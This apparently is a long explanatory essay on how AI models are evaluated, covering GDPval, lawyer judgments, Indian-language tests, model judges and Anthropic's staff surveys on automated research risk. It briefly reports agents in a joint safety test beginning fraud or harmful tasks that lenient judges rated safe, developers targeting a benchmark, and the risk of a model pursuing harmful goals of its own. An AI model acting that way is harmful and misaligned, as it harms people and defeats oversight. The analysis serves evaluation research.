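Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much time a model could save a professional who tries it once, reviews the result, and does the task personally if the result is not good enough. If w is the model's win rate, the expected time is

model's time + review time + (1 − w) × professional's time.

On the released tasks, a professional needed 404 minutes on average to do the work and 109 to review a model's output. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39.0%. If the professional reviews every GPT-5 output and redoes the task in the 61% of cases where it does not win, the average time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, which makes the professional 1.12 times as fast as working alone. With GPT-4o, the same professional would be slower than working alone, because they would have to redo the task after so many of the reviews.

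Each extra point of win rate saves about 4 minutes per task, so two models 5 points apart would differ by about 20 minutes. That matters to a firm with thousands of such tasks but hardly at all to someone with three. The formula understates the benefit of using a model because a professional can often repair a usable draft instead of starting again, but it also overstates the benefit by leaving out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses.

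### The latest GDPval results

In the 2026 slides, several models score above 50%, and the best wins or ties about 74% of comparisons with professionals. That model loses about 26%, so it wins more often than it loses unless nearly half of all comparisons are ties. The slides describe GDPval's method as blind comparison by experts but do not state who graded the updated results. If the automated grader did, the 74% is not directly comparable with the original study's 47.6%.

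Artificial Analysis (2026) adapted the tasks for a separate measure, GDPval-AA. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual scale means Sol would win about 56% of comparisons between them. Astra took 24 steps per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have done less work on each document. These ratings are not a substitute for new judgments from OpenAI's experts.

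As models improve, comparing them with a professional separates them less clearly. Suppose one model would win 55% of direct comparisons with another. If the better model beats the professional half the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the weaker one will do so 45% of the time, a gap of 5 points. If the better model beats the professional 90% of the time, the prediction for the weaker one is 88%, a gap of 2 points. Patwardhan and colleagues say they could replace the human baseline with increasingly strong models, which would restore the gap, but the scores would then no longer show how models compare with people.

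Developers have also begun to target GDPval. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* attributes part of the recent progress in office work to "targeted efforts to improve performance on evaluations such as GDPval". Such efforts may make models better at office work in general, or mostly at self-contained, fully specified tasks like those in GDPval. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their length, so that the model had to work out the missing context.

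Business use offers a rough outside check on GDPval. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that use of its most capable models grew faster in the kinds of department where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With so few departments, the 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so there may be no relationship.

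### Why comparing may be easier than rating

GDPval's graders compared pieces of work without giving them marks. The case for doing so goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who argued in 1927 that people tell two things apart more reliably than they put a value on one thing alone. In Thurstone's model, the same item makes a slightly different impression each time. The impressions vary around the item's true value μ with a standard deviation σ, and people choose whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the two impressions are independent,

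P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Bradley–Terry model expresses the same idea with a slightly different curve.

A comparison also cancels out the judge's severity. In a hypothetical example, two drafts differ in true quality by 5 points out of 100. Judges' impressions of a draft vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, and their severity varies with a standard deviation of 15 points. If different judges mark the two drafts, the better draft gets the higher mark 58% of the time. If a single judge compares them, the better draft wins 64% of the time.

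Another way to deal with unreliable impressions is to use a rubric, which replaces one overall judgement with many small ones, such as whether a memo states the filing deadline.

### JudgmentBench: the same lawyers, two methods

To compare the methods fairly, researchers need documents whose order of quality they know without using either method. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to create such documents using 30 tasks from a private collection owned by Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. One task was to rewrite a contract clause in the client's favour, and another was to find the weaknesses in an opponent's motion. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels, called excellent, good and intermediate. The prompt set the level by telling the model how much analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance to show, and all six always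 changed together.

The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level and either scored all three with Harvey's rubric or compared them in pairs. Lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

The researchers then pooled the judgements for each task and checked whether the levels came out in the intended order. Their main measure was a rank correlation, which is 1 for the intended order, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels change places and −1 for a complete reversal. Random orders average 0. The last three rows show the share of tasks in which the pooled result put the better level ahead:

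| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgements in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 min | 4.7 min |
| Good ahead of intermediate | 93% | 60% |
| Excellent ahead of good | 83% | 53% |
| Excellent ahead of intermediate | 97% | 57% |

With 30 tasks, none of the three rubric percentages differs significantly from the 50% expected by chance. Differences in how harshly lawyers score cannot explain this, because the same lawyer scored all three answers.

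The individual criteria suggest a better explanation. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on a single criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. Two memos can both earn the point for mentioning the deadline, even if only one explains what happens if the client misses it. In five rubrics that the researchers examined closely, most criteria related to the six qualities they had varied, but mainly to completeness. The result therefore applies to these rubrics, and others with more criteria about reasoning and judgement might have done better.

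### How weak judgements add up

One comparison matched the intended order only two times in three, yet the pooled comparisons recovered it almost perfectly. On average, 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each is right with probability 0.669 and they judge independently, the probability that at least nine of the 17 are right is

Σ C(17, k) × 0.669^k × 0.331^(17 − k), summed from k = 9 to 17, ≈ 0.93.

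C(17, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 17 lawyers are right. The observed figure averaged 91% over the three pairs of levels.

Pooling judgements magnifies small differences between methods. A single rubric comparison is right 54.2% of the time, and a majority of 17 is right only 64% of the time. The rank correlations of 0.908 and 0.150 therefore exaggerate how much better one lawyer judges by comparing drafts than by scoring them with a rubric. For a firm that will ask one partner to choose between two drafts, the relevant figures are 66.9% for comparing and 54.2% for rubric scoring.

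The calculation assumes that the lawyers' mistakes are unrelated. If so, two lawyers who are each right 66.9% of the time would agree in 0.669² + 0.331² = 55.7% of cases. The lawyers, who usually saw different versions of the answers, actually agreed in 55.3%. This is good evidence that they did not share strong leanings on particular tasks. But this comparison cannot detect a bias that works the same way on every task, because the 66.9% already includes its effect.

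The higher-quality answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so a judge who always picked the longer document would have chosen the better answer more often than any group of lawyers did.

### When the weaker answer is longer

Yang and colleagues tested this by reversing the lengths. They kept the excellent answer and generated a new version of the weaker one that was longer than it by about the same amount as the old version had been shorter. For example, if the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the new version had about 1,300. Twelve of the lawyers returned and judged 300 of these pairs, all based on pairs they had judged before. They preferred the excellent answer 70.3% of the time originally and 43.7% of the time after the reversal.

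The researchers separated the effect of length, L, from everything else, Q:

before: 70.3 = 50 + Q + L

after: 43.7 = 50 + Q − L

This gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0. About two thirds of the excellent answer's original advantage was associated with length, and with equal lengths it would have won about 57% of the time. The next table applies the earlier calculation to each of these rates:

| Situation | One judgement | Majority of 17 |
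|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, original lengths | 66.9% | 93% |
| Comparisons, equal lengths (estimate) | 57.0% | 72% |
| Rubric scores, original lengths | 54.2% | 64% |
| Comparisons, reversed lengths | 43.7% | 30% |

When each judge is more likely to choose the worse answer, adding judges makes the majority verdict less reliable. If 101 lawyers each independently had a 43.7% chance of choosing the excellent answer, a majority would choose it only about 10% of the time.

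If the answers were equal in length, comparisons would come close to the rubrics, but it is still unclear which method is better. Longer answers also have more chances to earn rubric points, and nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. The formula also assumes that reversing the lengths changed nothing else. Like style control, it cannot separate the effect of length from that of the useful analysis a longer answer may contain. The lawyers were not judging by length alone, since they chose the excellent answer about as often when the difference in length was large as when it was small. But they spent a median of under two minutes per comparison, so they may have taken shortcuts, although they saw each answer twice and could read faster the second time.

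This is close to the randomised trial that LMSYS proposed for Arena, but with lawyers instead of anonymous voters. The lawyers' preferences were evidently still associated with length, despite their professional training.

### Was the intended order the right one?

The test assumes that the "excellent" answers really were better. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience reviewed the approach and found the differences realistic. But the most senior judges in the study agreed with the intended order least often. Lawyers with four to seven years' experience preferred the higher-level answer 74.3% of the time, while those with 20 years or more did so only 55.7% of the time. The senior group had just seven members, so the gap may reflect individual taste. It may also mean that experienced lawyers value something the prompts did not vary, such as brevity.

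Competing models are harder to tell apart than these answers. All three levels came from one model with the same formatting rules, and each level was better or worse than the others in every respect. Rival models are more likely to have different strengths, as Claude and GPT-5 did in GDPval. JudgmentBench also tested answers that were strong in some qualities and weak in others. Comparisons kept their advantage over rubrics, but the judge in that test was GPT-5.4, not a lawyer.

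The number of judges a firm needs also depends on the size of the difference between models. A win rate of 66.9% corresponds to a gap of about 120 points on Arena's scale, roughly three times the gap between first and 23rd place. If lawyers preferred one leading model's memos only 52% of the time, a majority vote among 17 lawyers would pick that model 57% of the time, and a firm would need far more judges, as with close pairs on Arena.

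### What rubrics are still good for

A comparison shows which of two memos is better, but not whether either is safe to send to a client. In GDPval, much of the work that lost was usable, and comparing two bad pieces of work still produces a winner. A rubric can set a minimum standard, and a client or regulator who doubts the score can check each point.

A rubric's failures are also easier to trace, because its points and deductions can be examined separately, which a set of bare preferences would not allow. When GPT-5.4 applied Harvey's rubrics, the average points earned rose with the intended level, from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3. But the average deductions for errors and irrelevant material also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0. The totals were therefore 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, which put the excellent answers last. Without the deductions, the share of tasks in which excellent beat intermediate rose from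 37% to 83%. Removing the deductions from the lawyers' scores made little difference, so the problem there lay in the criteria that earned points.

The two methods can also work together. Yang and colleagues suggest having judges read the rubric as a guide before they compare, without filling it in. A lawyer would then have the missed deadline in mind but could still prefer the memo with the better argument. GDPval's graders choose first and then write down why. If the same reason keeps appearing, OpenAI can turn it into a criterion for the next round.

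## Indian languages: native speakers against automatic judges

Skilled graders need hours to compare finished work, so developers would like to automate this. Two studies of Indian languages tested how well programs can replace native speakers. One compared people with an automatic metric, and the other with model judges.

### Hindi, Telugu and Kannada in Latin letters

Many Indians type their own languages in Latin letters. "Aap kaise hain", for example, is Hindi for "how are you?". In *The Invisible Gap*, Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026) gave four models 142 English question-and-answer pairs and asked for versions in Hindi, Telugu and Kannada, all written in Latin letters.

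Their main metric uses BGE-M3, a model that turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions, even if the texts are in different languages. If **a** is the vector of the English answer and **b** is the vector of the romanised version, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

**a** · **b** / (|**a**| |**b**|).

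GPT-5.5 averaged 0.790 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.786, practically a tie on a measure that gives 1 to two vectors pointing the same way. One native speaker of each language also rated a smaller set of responses. Their ratings averaged 10.73 out of 12 for GPT-5.5 and 9.30 for Claude.

The metric rewards closeness to the English text, so an exact copy of that text gets the highest score. Qwen3.5-35B sometimes returned the English unchanged when it should have produced Telugu. Those copies scored 1.000, while its Telugu responses averaged 0.67. Sharma and colleagues therefore gave a zero to exact copies, as well as to empty responses, endless repetition and any use of native script. But the rule does not cover English text that is not an exact copy. When the task called for a recipe in Kannada, Qwen wrote one in English, which scored 0.98 on the metric and 0 from the native speaker.

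A response can also be in the right language and still sound wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash often kept English sentence structure and put Indian words into it. Gemini also used formal, Sanskrit-derived words in casual Hindi. This is a fault of register, the level of formality that suits the situation. The native speakers scored five qualities:

| Quality | Maximum | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gap |
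|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness and fluency | 3 | 2.49 | 2.05 | 0.44 |
| Grammar | 2 | 1.93 | 1.66 | 0.27 |
| Word choice | 2 | 1.97 | 1.70 | 0.27 |
| Usability | 3 | 2.40 | 2.15 | 0.25 |
| Register | 2 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 0.21 |

Sharma and colleagues attribute Claude's lower total mainly to naturalness and register. Naturalness did contribute the most, but register the least. Elsewhere they describe Claude's prose as the most natural-sounding, which is hard to reconcile with these scores.

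### How much 72 ratings can support

The metric and the native speakers both ranked GPT-5.5 above Claude, so the speakers changed only the apparent size of the gap. This agreement depends on the rule that set nine of Claude's responses and two of GPT-5.5's to zero. Without those responses, Claude's average would be about 0.803 and GPT-5.5's 0.794, so the similarity scores alone slightly favour Claude.

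Sharma and colleagues calculate that the metric understates GPT-5.5's lead over Claude by a factor of 357, which is the lead of 1.43 in the human ratings divided by the lead of 0.004 on the metric. But the human ratings use a 12-point scale, and the metric runs from 0 to 1. It is fairer to divide each lead by the difference between the best and worst of the four models' scores on the same scale. GPT-5.5's lead is 23% of that difference in the human ratings and 3% on the metric, so the metric understates it by a factor of about eight.

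The 1.43-point gap in the speakers' ratings is uncertain because they rated only 72 responses, or about 18 per model. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the standard error of the gap is 2.5 × √(2/18) = 0.83 points. The gap is then 1.7 standard errors, short of the 1.96 usually required for statistical significance. It would meet that threshold only if the standard deviation were below about 2.2 points.

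The researchers' choice of responses is a bigger problem. They included many likely failures, such as responses containing native script, and Claude produced more of those than GPT-5.5. If three of Claude's 18 rated responses were failures with about 2 points each, and the other 15 were as good as GPT-5.5's, Claude's average would be 9.3, which is the score it got. Yet only 2% of all Claude's responses broke the rules badly enough to get a zero. The metric's averages cover all the responses, so the two methods' scores are not based on the same material.

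The ratings are strong evidence that Qwen, which averaged 4.48, was far behind, but only weak evidence that native speakers would usually prefer GPT-5.5 to Claude. If the standard deviation is 2.5 points, about 48 randomly chosen responses from each model would give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.43 points. Having more than one rater per language would also help show whether the preference is widely shared.

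Sharma and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 score responses as a reference for the raters, who were told to judge for themselves. Claude's scores differed from the raters' by about 4 points out of 12 on average. Claude gave one of Gemini's responses 10.4, while the native speaker gave it 3.

### Health questions and two model judges

Hamna, Bhat and colleagues studied model judges more systematically in mid-2025 for *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2026). They interviewed five Indian health organisations about what people ask, then paid native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam to write 810 questions. One question is whether papaya leaves really help against dengue, and another is from a person with diabetes who does not feel like taking the tablets.

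Three models answered the questions: Qwen3, Llama 3.1 405B and Sarvam-M, developed by an Indian company. Native speakers and two model judges, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M itself, rated each answer "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness.

The model judges gave nearly every answer close to full marks, while people's ratings were lower and varied about four times as much. The judges' ratings of individual answers correlated only weakly with people's, at about 0.13, compared with 0.40 between the two judges. Agreement was lowest on helpfulness, where Sarvam-M's correlation with people was 0.02.

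Inconsistent human ratings could explain part of this. If two people's ratings had a correlation of 0.3, even a judge that perfectly matched their shared opinion would have a correlation of only √0.3, or about 0.55, with either of them. Hamna and colleagues do not report how well the raters agreed. But for inconsistency alone to reduce a perfect judge's correlation to 0.13, the correlation between two people would have to be 0.13², or about 0.02. The judges must have missed much of what people responded to, unless people rated almost at random.

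The raters were not doctors and found accuracy hard to assess. Their ratings are better evidence of whether an answer was clear and useful than of whether it was medically correct.

When Hamna and colleagues asked for direct comparisons, native speakers and both automatic judges ranked Llama last. Native speakers ranked Qwen3 first, but GPT-4o ranked Sarvam-M first, so a developer choosing between those two models would have got a different answer from GPT-4o than from native speakers.

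### How a model judge works, and its biases

To use a model judge, an evaluator writes a prompt that contains the original question, one or two answers and instructions, often with a rubric. The judge returns a score or names the better answer, usually with reasons. This is much cheaper than asking people, and the evaluator can repeat it whenever a new model comes out. Repeating an evaluation is hard with human experts. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of business decisions that relies on them, warns that adding newer models becomes impractical once the original experts are no longer available.

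Model judges became popular partly because Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another (cited in *Conversation-as-Data RAG*, 2026). *Conversation-as-Data RAG* also describes a test in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10, but its scores separated only three levels of quality as judged by people.

Researchers have found several biases in model judges:

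- **Position:** the judge favours the answer in a particular place, such as the first. VibeCheck's remedy, running each comparison in both orders, doubles the cost.
- **Length:** the judge favours longer answers, as many human judges do.
- **Self-preference:** the judge favours its own answers or those of related models. This is a particular problem when the judge's developer is also a competitor. Sarvam-M did not show it clearly in the health study, since it preferred Qwen3's answers to its own.

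*Relative Bias* (2025) points out that verdicts can also change when the evaluator rewords the prompt or alters its formatting. Unlike a panel of people with different habits, a single judge model applies the same bias to every answer, so more verdicts from it cannot average the bias out.

### When judges match people

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, makes the best case for replacing human graders with model judges. The researchers tested five ways of setting up a model judge on four collections of answers that experts had already graded. The simplest method, a single rubric, came closest to the experts' grades. In several cases it was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders and took less than a thousandth of the time and money. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria made the judge less accurate.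 This is good evidence for using model judges in place of non-experts with a rubric, but not in place of experts, because the experts' grades were the standard of accuracy.

Model judges do much worse when quality is a matter of taste. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. They removed texts with obvious errors and pairs with large differences in length, and kept a pair only if at least two of three trained annotators preferred the same text. Fourteen model judges chose the preferred text 53.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The best judge reached 68.7% on the English pairs.

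A much smaller model trained specifically to predict preferences reached 81.8% on the English pairs, so the task is possible for a machine. But two similar models scored only 57% and 63%, and developers would need human preferences to find out which model works.

A judge also needs to know the subject. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, asked models about the customs of the Igbo people of Nigeria, such as what it means when a kola nut breaks into five parts. A native linguist and Gemini 2.0 Flash both graded 1,238 answers. They agreed closely on language quality (kappa 0.83), though some models' attempts to write Igbo broke down completely and were easy to grade. They barely agreed on whether the answers were true to Igbo culture (kappa below 0.12), and Gemini was too generous. When Gemini answered such questions itself, the linguist rated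 only 26% of its explanations fully correct. There was only one linguist, so some of the disagreement may reflect that person's own standards.

### Ranking models and judging safety

Errors on single answers would matter less if they cancelled out in a ranking. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, had five judges compare every pair of 22 models on 750 prompts, and checked the resulting rankings against Arena's. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau ranged from 0.33 to 0.51, so the worst judge put about 67% of pairs in the same order as Arena's voters did, and the best about 76%.

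Some of this disagreement has causes other than errors by the judges. Arena's voters ask a different mix of questions and have their own biases. Some of the 22 models may also have been too close in quality for either method to rank reliably.

Many evaluators save money by comparing every model with one fixed opponent, called an anchor, instead of with every other model. An anchor that is too strong wastes most of the effort. OpenAI's o3 beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the others compared. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that, with o3 as the anchor, an evaluator would need 1,372 prompts to detect a 55% win rate between two other models. They recommend an anchor from the middle of the group. GDPval's human baseline has the same weakness when models beat the professional nearly every time.

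In safety tests, a lenient judge can be more dangerous than one that ranks models wrongly. Government bodies from several countries and the European Commission jointly tested whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak private information, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Depending on the language, one model judge disagreed with human annotators on 15 to 36% of tasks about whether the agent had behaved safely, and the other disagreed on 23 to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

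The judges were usually more lenient than people, although both were stricter in Mandarin. In one task, the judges classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In another, a judge noted that the agent had begun a harmful task but still recorded the result as an outright refusal. Human annotators also disagreed about some borderline tasks, so the judges may not have been wrong every time. But an evaluator who relied on the judges would probably have rated the agents as safer than people did.

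### Correcting a judge with human labels

An evaluator can keep a biased judge if people measure its bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a method called prediction-powered inference. The judge marks a large number of answers, and people mark a small random sample of similar answers, which the judge marks too. The corrected pass rate is

judge's pass rate on all answers − (judge's pass rate on the sample − people's pass rate on the sample).

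Suppose an automatic judge passes 60% of 10,000 answers. On a sample of 400, it passes 62% and people pass 50%, so its pass rate is 12 points too high. The corrected rate is 60 − 12 = 48%.

This removes the bias on average, but the estimate of the bias has its own chance error. If the judge wrongly passes 16% of the sample and wrongly fails 4%, the standard error of the corrected rate is about 2.2 points. The 400 human labels alone would have given 2.5 points. Reaching 2.2 points without the judge would take about 510 human labels, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts add only as much precision as about 110 more human labels. A refinement that gives an unreliable judge less weight would reduce the standard error to about 2.0 points, equivalent to using about 630 human labels.

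*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses another correction, based on how often the judge passes good answers and how often it fails bad ones. METR's adjustment for strict software maintainers uses the same idea. Either way, an evaluator comparing models needs human labels for each of them. If a judge scores one model 12 points too high and a related model 15 points too high, applying the same correction to both would leave a false gap of 3 points, which may be larger than the true difference.

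### Why the saving is small at the frontier

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if an automatic judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging, no method of correcting its judgements can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

If the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited, and the evaluator gives them the best possible weight, the number of human labels needed falls to 1 − r² of what it would be without the judge, where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. For example, a judge might mark 90% of answers correctly and wrongly pass as many answers as it wrongly fails. For a model that gets half its answers right, r is then 0.8 and the evaluator needs 36% as many human labels. For a model that gets 90% right, r falls to 0.44 and the evaluator needs 80% as many.

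The judge is equally accurate in both cases, but the better model makes fewer mistakes. Out of 1,000 answers, the better model gets 100 wrong, and the judge misjudges 100. In the best case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers, and its only mistakes are rejecting 100 correct ones. Half of its rejections are then false alarms, and the evaluator still needs 56% as many human labels as without the judge. As judge and model both approach perfect accuracy, this best case approaches the 50% limit.

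New leading models are often at least as good as any model available to judge them, so the limit applies to the models evaluators most want to compare. Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings in practice than the limit allows. If the correlation of 0.13 from the Indian health study held for each model's answers, a judge would reduce the number of human labels needed by less than 2%.

The limit does not apply if the judge is more accurate than the model, which is possible when checking an answer is easier than producing it. A judge that can run a program or look up a source may catch mistakes it would have made itself. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges that make such checks. But a source is unlikely to settle whether a sentence sounds natural to a Telugu speaker.

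### Dividing the work

Hamna and colleagues suggest using model judges to rank large numbers of answers and pick out cases for review, while people check the most important or risky ones. A judge can assess thousands of answers after every change to a model, and could quickly catch a sudden rise in answers in the wrong language.

People also need to check some answers chosen at random. If they see only the answers the judge flagged, they will never find the ones it wrongly passed, and lenient judges make that mistake often. The random sample should cover every model and language being compared, because a judge that works well in English may fail in Hindi. The evaluator should also repeat the check when adding a new model, since the old judge may find the new model's mistakes harder to detect.

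Evaluators can then stop collecting human votes on pairs of models that are already clearly separated and collect more on the closest pairs. Choosing pairs based on earlier results can invalidate ordinary error estimates, so *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the correction to account for this.

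## Anthropic's staff surveys: judging a model after the tests are saturated

Anthropic has surveyed its own researchers and engineers about whether a new model could do a junior colleague's job. It used to rely on automated tests to show that its models could not, until the models scored too high for the tests to rule it out.

Whether a model can do AI research matters for safety because such a model might speed up progress until Anthropic can no longer assess and manage the risks in time. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it wrote for itself, therefore included a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then need a certain level of security, which its leading models already had, and a written argument that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing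 harmful goals of its own.

### Three surveys

A low score on the tests was good evidence that a model was below the threshold, because a junior researcher should be able to do the tasks. A high score did not show that the model had crossed it, because the tasks were short and well defined, while a researcher's job involves weeks of loosely specified work. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on one set of research tasks. Anthropic would have ruled the ability out if the score had been below 0.6.

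The system card for Opus 4.5, a report published with the model's release, describes a survey of 18 Anthropic staff, mainly from the 30 heaviest users of the company's coding tool, Claude Code. They spent more than two hours testing the model on their own research and engineering tasks, then estimated how much it increased their productivity. Anthropic also asked them whether the model could completely automate a junior researcher's job. None thought it had crossed that threshold, though two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats. The survey was one of several inputs to the decision.

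For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the survey became the main evidence. Anthropic questioned 16 staff, this time including people who were not heavy users. It asked whether better tools and scaffolding (the software that runs a model as an agent) were likely to make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

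Several of these last five had given inconsistent answers, such as that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. It then gave the result as 0 of 16.

Anthropic also found real research tasks that Opus 4.6 had failed and a junior researcher would have found straightforward. But it called the case against the model having crossed the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model".

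In April 2026, one of 18 respondents to an Anthropic staff survey thought Claude Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of that model's system card. By then the model had saturated all the automated tests of research ability. The card also included examples of how the model fell short of Anthropic's researchers and engineers. These examples are useful to outsiders, who can dispute a specific failure more easily than a survey result.

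Anthropic has since compared some new models with stronger ones it had already assessed. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) concluded that the model did not advance the capability frontier, and its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) concluded that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. These comparisons are reasonable, but they make any mistake about the strongest model more serious, because the company may repeat it when assessing weaker ones.

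### What the counts can support

The samples were small. The last column of this table gives the range of "yes" shares among all comparable staff that would be consistent with each result, if the respondents had been a random sample:

| Survey | Thought the model could do the job | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0 of 18 | 0–19% |
| Opus 4.6, first answers | 5 of 16 | 11–59% |
| Opus 4.6, after follow-up | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
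| Mythos Preview | 1 of 18 | 0–27% |

(One of the 16 respondents on Opus 4.6 never gave a final answer, as explained below.)

The first answers on Opus 4.6 are consistent with more than half of the staff believing that the model could soon do the job. The figures also can't show a trend, because Anthropic changed both the kind of people it asked and the question between the first two surveys. It first asked about the model as it was, then about what the model could be turned into within three months.

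A larger sample would measure staff opinion more precisely, but staff could still be wrong about what the model can do, because colleagues who use the same tools and talk every day may share the same mistakes. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, saw clear potential for groupthink and for social and professional pressure. The respondents worked for the company that made the model, and they knew which model they were judging.

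The threshold was also vague. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic decided in advance that the model would count as below the threshold if fewer than half of the respondents thought it could automate the job and their median estimate of productivity was less than three times normal. Eight of the 18 respondents could have said yes and the first condition would still have been met. The median estimate was a gain of 100%, or twice normal output, but the mean was 220%, or 3.2 times. If Anthropic had used the mean, the same answers would not have put the model below the threshold. For Opus 4.6 it set no rule in advance, and said only that it would expect many "yes" answers across most or all departments if a model had crossed the threshold.

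### Why ask the staff at all?

Anthropic argues that measuring a model's effect on its own research could be cheaper and more accurate than building a representative set of test tasks. Its staff know what a junior researcher does, including the parts that are hard to turn into a test. They reported that Opus 4.6 lacked taste in finding simple solutions, missed consequences of its changes that no test covered, and lost track of context in large codebases. Some thought it had enough "raw power" for a junior researcher's job and had seen it finish a week's work in less than a day with some help.

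Choosing whom to survey involves a trade-off, because people who rarely use the model may not know what it can do, while the heaviest users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate. Anthropic acknowledges both problems and wants to survey a wider range of staff.

Anthropic also points out that it already relies on expert judgement to assess other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. But some of those assessments are better designed than the staff surveys. In one trial of Opus 4.6, Anthropic split 20 biologists with doctorates into two groups, one that could use the model and one that had only the internet. Independent experts graded their reports, so the result didn't depend on how much the biologists thought the model had helped them. Anthropic could assess research ability in a similar way, for example by asking staff to grade projects by a model and by junior researchers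 without telling them which were which.

### METR's review

In its *Risk Report* of February 2026, Anthropic stated that none of the participants in the Opus 4.6 survey believed the model met the threshold, and rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low". METR, the evaluator that ran the study of software maintainers, objected to this use of the survey on several grounds in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

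The most serious problem was with the answer options. The most sceptical was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 respondents had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could be turned into a replacement within three months, they would all still have answered "unlikely", which would be a poor basis for calling a risk very low. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

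The survey's wording may also have influenced staff. It opened with a statement that the survey was a main input to deciding whether the model needed the next level of safeguards. The key question was in a table whose heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

METR considered the follow-up a minor issue. It saw only summaries of the conversations, but found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. Even without pressure, contacting only the people who said yes can correct only mistaken yes answers. For example, if five of 16 people believe a model can do the job, but two of them tick "unlikely" by mistake and two of the other 11 tick "likely" by mistake, the first count is still five, which is correct. After a follow-up with only the people who ticked "likely", it falls to three. Anthropic could have avoided this by checking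 everyone's answers or a random selection of them.

The review also showed that one of the five had never changed their answer to "unlikely". Anthropic thought this person was clearly answering a different question. METR (2026) considered it inaccurate to count the missing answer as a "no" and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, mainly because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report.

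This kind of check takes time. METR began the review in March and published it in May. By then Anthropic had announced the more capable Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions.

There is also no evidence from public use for a model that stays inside the company. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Staff impressions make up a larger share of the evidence about such a model, unless the company gives outsiders access.

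### Can people judge how much AI helps them?

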